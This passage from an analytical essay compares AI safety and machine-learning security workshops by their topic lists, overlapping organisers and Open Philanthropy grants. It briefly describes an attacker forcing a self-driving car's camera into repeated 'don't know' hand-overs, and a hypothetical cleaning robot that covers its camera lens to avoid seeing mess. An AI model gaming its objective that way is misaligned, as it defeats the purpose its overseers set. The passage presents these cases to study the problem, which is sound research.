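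Three of the four safety calls name interpretability, but only one of the six security calls does. The difference is smaller for privacy, which three security calls and one safety call name. Only one call of each kind names fairness. SafeML's organisers assumed a designer who wants a fair system, while ICLR 2020's assumed an owner who may not.

The six doubtful cases are doubtful because their wording is ambiguous. The Reliable ML organisers, for example, asked about "corrupted training data", which could come from a faulty sensor or a saboteur. The NIPS 2017 security organisers wanted analysis of "present or future" misuse but did not mention more advanced systems.

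### Measuring the overlap

The Jaccard index measures how similar two lists are. It is the number of topics in both calls divided by the number in either:

J = topics in both ÷ topics in at least one.

It is 1 when two lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

For example, the NIPS 2017 computer security call has three ticks, for attacks at test time, poisoning and machine learning for security. The 2022 ML Safety call has eight, including all three of these. Three topics are therefore in both calls and 3 + 8 − 3 = 8 are in at least one, so the index is 3/8, or about 0.38.

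Eleven calls make 55 pairs. The table leaves out the ten that involve the joint workshop.

| Pairs | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety calls | 0.55 | 0.80, Reliable ML and Aligned AI | 0.38, Reliable ML and SafeML |
| Two security calls | 0.47 | 0.67, three pairs (AISec with DLS; NIPS 2017 with DLS and with NeurIPS 2018) | 0.20, DLS and ICLR 2020 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0.44, ML Safety and ICML 2019 | 0, SafeML with NIPS 2017, DLS and NeurIPS 2018 |

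The highest score, 0.80, is for two workshops with three organisers in common (Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Duvenaud), so it partly reflects how consistent those three were from one year to the next. The zeros are more surprising because SafeML has one of the longest lists. The NIPS 2017 security workshop listed three of the ten topics, and three chosen at random would have had a 1 in 120 chance of missing all seven of SafeML's.

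The 2021 joint workshop was slightly closer to the security calls (average similarity 0.35) than to the safety calls (0.29). Its accepted papers were much more lopsided.

The index gives low scores to lists of different lengths. Both of the NeurIPS 2018 call's ticks are among the ML Safety call's eight, but the pair scores only 2/8, or 0.25. Dividing by the length of the shorter list instead would give 1. The ML Safety call contains every tick in six of the other ten calls (two on safety, three on security and the joint one). The other four all list privacy, which Hendrycks and colleagues had left out as a related field. The 2022 organisers had therefore moved much closer to a common list five years after the security and alignment workshops met on separate days in Long Beach. On the ordinary index, their call averages 0.29 with the security calls, about twice the other three safety calls'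 average of 0.14.

The results also depend on the coding. Counting all six doubtful cases as ticks raises the average score between safety and security from 0.18 to 0.25, while the averages within safety and within security become 0.62 and 0.48, so the gap between the two sides is fairly solid. The ranking of individual pairs is not reliable, because AISec and the ICML 2019 workshop become the closest pair, at 0.80, and no pair scores zero any longer.

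The scores also depend on the choice of topics. Formal verification is not among the ten, although the organisers of SafeML, the joint workshop and three of the security workshops all named it. Adding it would raise the score of SafeML and the NIPS 2017 workshop from 0 to 1/11, or 0.09. A tick also gives a passing mention the same weight as a central theme, so the single mention of "adversarial data" by Aligned AI's organisers, in a parenthesis, counts as much as AISec's history of work on evading detectors.

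### Systems that say "don't know"

Some of the overlap is in methods, which the table doesn't record. Aligned AI's organisers listed "KWIK-style learning" among the ways to make AI systems reliable. A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner must either give an answer that is accurate to within a set tolerance or say that it doesn't know, which it may do only a limited number of times. The organisers of the ICLR 2020 security workshop made nearly the same suggestion, that classifiers be allowed to answer "don't know".

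The same system can look good to one group and bad to the other. Suppose a self-driving car's camera system makes one decision a second and returns control to the driver whenever it doesn't know. If that happens for one image in 1,000, the driver has to take over 3.6 times an hour, which might be acceptable if the system never acts on a wrong answer. But if somebody finds a printed pattern that always produces "don't know" and sticks it on a bridge, every car that passes hands over control at the same place, even though the system still meets its specification by never giving a wrong answer. Biggio and Roli's threat model covers this, since an attacker in it may aim to make a system useless to its legitimate users. The KWIK limit on "don't know" answers bounds how much a learner needs to be taught, but doesn't stop an attacker from finding inputs that a finished system refuses.

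### Whom the organisers wanted to bring in

Most of the organisers also named the fields they hoped to attract, and the two sides differed more clearly in these than in their topics. Safety organisers repeatedly invited security researchers. NeurIPS's description of the 2016 Reliable ML workshop lists security beside human-robot interaction, causal inference and multi-agent systems. ICML's listing for the 2017 edition keeps security but replaces causal inference and multi-agent systems with reinforcement learning, game theory and cognitive science. SafeML's organisers also named security.

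In 2017 and 2018, organisers of the security workshops wanted to bring together computer security and machine learning. They added privacy at ICML 2019, and fairness and ethics at ICLR 2020. None of them named AI safety until the joint workshop in 2021.

The security workshops' organisers may not have thought of safety as a separate field that needed an invitation. SafeML's organisers were mainly concerned with a different gap, between researchers on near-term and long-term safety, and they also hoped to persuade ICLR's attendees that "positive impact does not come for free". Still, the invitations were lopsided, and the security workshops' calls before 2021 gave readers little sign that safety workshops existed.

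### The people on both sides

Six people organised, helped to steer or gave invited talks at both safety and security workshops. The table covers the three Reliable ML editions, Aligned AI, SafeML, the 2019 SafeAI workshop and the ML Safety Workshop on the safety side, and AISec, DLS and the four security workshops at machine learning conferences on the security side. It leaves out the joint workshop, reviewers and accepted papers' authors, so it understates the contact between the two groups.

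| Person | Safety workshops | Security workshops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Organised all three Reliable ML editions, Aligned AI and ML Safety | Organised NIPS 2017, NeurIPS 2018 and ICML 2019 | 8 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Spoke at Reliable ML (Barcelona), Aligned AI, SafeAI and SafeML | Spoke at NIPS 2017 and DLS 2018 | 6 |
| Percy Liang | Organised both 2016 editions of Reliable ML | Organised NIPS 2017 and ICML 2019 | 4 |
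| Dawn Song | Organised ML Safety | Organised NIPS 2017 and ICML 2019, spoke at DLS 2018 | 4 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Organised ML Safety | Spoke at DLS 2019, organised ICLR 2020 | 3 |
| Bo Li | Spoke at ML Safety | Organised NIPS 2017 and ICML 2019 | 3 |

The ICML 2019 entries come from ICML (2019), whose workshop book lists ten organisers. The source for Carlini's 2019 talk is IEEE's *2nd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2019).

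Steinhardt and Goodfellow made 14 of the 28 appearances, including nine of the 14 at safety workshops. At least one of them took part in every safety workshop in the table. None of the other four people on the list was an organiser or invited speaker at Aligned AI, SafeAI or SafeML.

Steinhardt worked on both subjects and could shape the calls. Some of the questions he helped write for Reliable ML, on adaptation and monitoring, reappeared almost word for word in SafeML's call, probably because Adrian Weller helped organise both workshops. Goodfellow argued at successive safety workshops that aligned systems need robust models. This gave his audiences a security researcher's view of their subject, but it fell short of joint work. After SafeML in May 2019, none of the six appears at another safety workshop until December 2022, though this count excludes later editions of SafeAI.

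Fewer speakers crossed over in the other direction. All six had published on attacks or defences. People known mainly for safety or governance seldom gave invited talks at security workshops, and the clearest example of one who did is Allan Dafoe, at NIPS 2017.

SafeML's home page lists 44 people, apparently its reviewers (ICLR, 2019). Six of them had been on the 34-member programme committee of the NeurIPS security workshop five months earlier: Anish Athalye, Rudy Bunel, Carlini, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Xiaowei Huang and Eric Wong. Of the 44, only Carlini had been on AISec's 29-member committee in 2017. Contact between safety and security thus came mostly through people who already attended machine learning conferences, and very little of it involved the older security community, which worked on spam and malware and met at ACM's conference.

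Working at the same university didn't guarantee contact. Seven of the 13 people on the programme committee for the NIPS 2017 security workshop were at Berkeley, as were Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, who helped to organise the Aligned AI workshop the next day. None of the seven organised Aligned AI or gave an invited talk there. Two of them, Xinyun Chen and Bo Li, later ran the joint workshop with Song, who had been on the security workshop's steering committee. This may partly explain why the joint workshop attracted so many security papers.

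### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy treated the two subjects as related from early on. It sponsored the Barcelona edition of Reliable ML in 2016 and then a series of security workshops. It classed the security grants under its programme on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence.

| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computer security workshop, NIPS 2017 | $6,771 |
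| Security workshop, NeurIPS 2018: best paper award and travel | Not given |
| Trustworthy ML workshop, ICLR 2020: best paper awards | $3,500 |
| Joint workshop, ICLR 2021 | $3,000 |
| Research by Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr at Stanford | $100,000 |
| Research by Gary McGraw, Berryville Institute of Machine Learning | $150,000 |

The three workshop grants with known amounts total $13,271, about a nineteenth of the $250,000 for the two research projects and less than a seventh of the prize money at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop. Grants of this size pay for prizes and plane tickets, which could make a workshop more attractive, but the organisers could probably have run their workshops without the grants.

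According to ICLR, the organisers used Open Philanthropy's support in 2021 for a best paper award of $1,000, an honourable mention of $500 and free conference registration for 25 people. If they spent exactly the $3,000, that leaves $60 per registration. Three of the 25 (Yoshihiro Okawa, Mengdi Xu and Mantas Mazeika) had papers on safety constraints or alignment. Most of the others had papers on attacks and defences, in line with the papers accepted.

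There is hardly any published reasoning for the workshop grants, but there is more for the gift for Boneh and Tramèr. Open Philanthropy wrote that security research probes the worst-case performance of learned models, and called it a promising way of ensuring that models are "doing the right thing" in general. It made the gift because it considered Tramèr a very strong doctoral student, thought excellent security work would be very important for AI safety, and expected more money for neighbouring areas to move the field in a direction it liked. It described the gift as a "small nudge" in that direction.

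The weak point in this reasoning is the step from worst-case performance to doing the right thing. Suppose a cleaning robot loses one point for each piece of mess its camera sees. Security researchers might prove that nobody can hide a sweet wrapper from the camera by slightly altering the picture. With five wrappers on the floor, the robot still scores −5, but it can score 0 by covering its lens. The proof is sound, but it doesn't prevent this because the mistake is in the objective. The reasoning works better when the objective is itself a learned model, as Goodfellow argued at Aligned AI, because an agent can then exploit the model's errors.

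Open Philanthropy's grant to Berryville was closer to traditional security. It paid for McGraw's team to build a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning and to do an architectural risk analysis, in which engineers examine each part of a system's design for ways it could fail or be attacked. This resembles what SafeAI's organisers wanted from safety engineering more than anything in the other security calls.

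A few people were also involved in more than one of these workshops or grants. Daniel Dewey investigated the grants for NIPS 2017, ICLR 2020, Boneh and Tramèr, and Berryville. Catherine Olsson, who worked with him on the Berryville grant, had reviewed papers for the NeurIPS 2018 security workshop while at Google and was on the closing panel of the joint workshop in 2021.

There is little sign that the foundation influenced what the workshops covered. The 2017 organisers had invited analysis of future misuse, the topic closest to the foundation's concerns, but the 2018 organisers dropped it from their list while accepting the foundation's sponsorship. The 2021 organisers did invite papers on "futuristic concerns". Open Philanthropy described their workshop as a meeting of experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety, but the organisers had already described it in almost the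 same words. It seems more likely that the foundation chose workshops it already approved of. The grants are good evidence that one funder thought security research would help with long-term risk, but they don't show whether the researchers who received the money agreed.

### Later views of the divide

Researchers still disagree about how to define the two fields, so whether there was a divide depends partly on the definitions used. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote that the two disciplines had evolved separately and that their communities still used basic terms inconsistently. Xiangyu Qi had presented a paper on backdoors at the 2021 joint workshop, and two of its organisers, Li and Song, co-wrote the 2024 paper. This account of the separation therefore comes from people who had tried to end it. They knew both fields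 well but had a reason to see a gap that needed closing.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) broadly distinguish safety, the prevention of unintended harm, from security, the protection against deliberate attack. They also describe how a failure of one can cause a failure of the other. Amodei and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2016, when they separated accidents from attacks.

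The distinction is clear enough for single problems, but the workshops didn't keep to it. Uesato and colleagues presented their study of rare crashes at a security workshop, although it involves no attacker and so counts as safety research. By the same definition, most of SafeML's 14 papers on adversarial examples would be security research. If the definition is right, the two sets of workshops shared many topics, and authors often sent papers to whichever venue suited them. This weakens the case that the workshops covered different topics, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the invitations about whom the organisers had in mind.

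Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh come closest to disputing the divide in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found much practical work on current systems, including on adversarial robustness. They argue that safety research extends older engineering practice and that people shouldn't have to accept arguments about existential risk to take part. On this view, AISec was publishing safety research years before ICML hosted a safety workshop.

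Some people in the safety community regarded the security workshops as safety work at the time. Krakovna's review of NIPS 2017 for the Future of Life Institute counted them as near-term safety, and Open Philanthropy's grants rest on a similar judgement. But these opinions all come from the safety side. AISec's organisers did not describe their own work as safety in their calls for papers from 2014 to 2017, and the lists of related workshops that security researchers compiled in 2022 and 2023 included only one with "safety" in its title. Safety researchers seem to have regarded security as part of their subject, while most security researchers did not see safety as part of theirs.

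Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. The workshops are therefore not the only place where contact between fields depends on a few people. These figures don't necessarily apply to security, though. The ICLR 2020 security workshop and the NeurIPS 2022 trustworthy machine learning workshop both included fairness and ethics, so some of the people counted as ethics researchers may already have been close to security.

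AISec's 2026 call has a new safety heading that includes specification gaming (a misspecified objective) and scalable oversight, neither of which is ticked in AISec's 2017 row in the table. Adding just those two ticks would raise the row's overlap with Aligned AI from 0.14 to 0.43.
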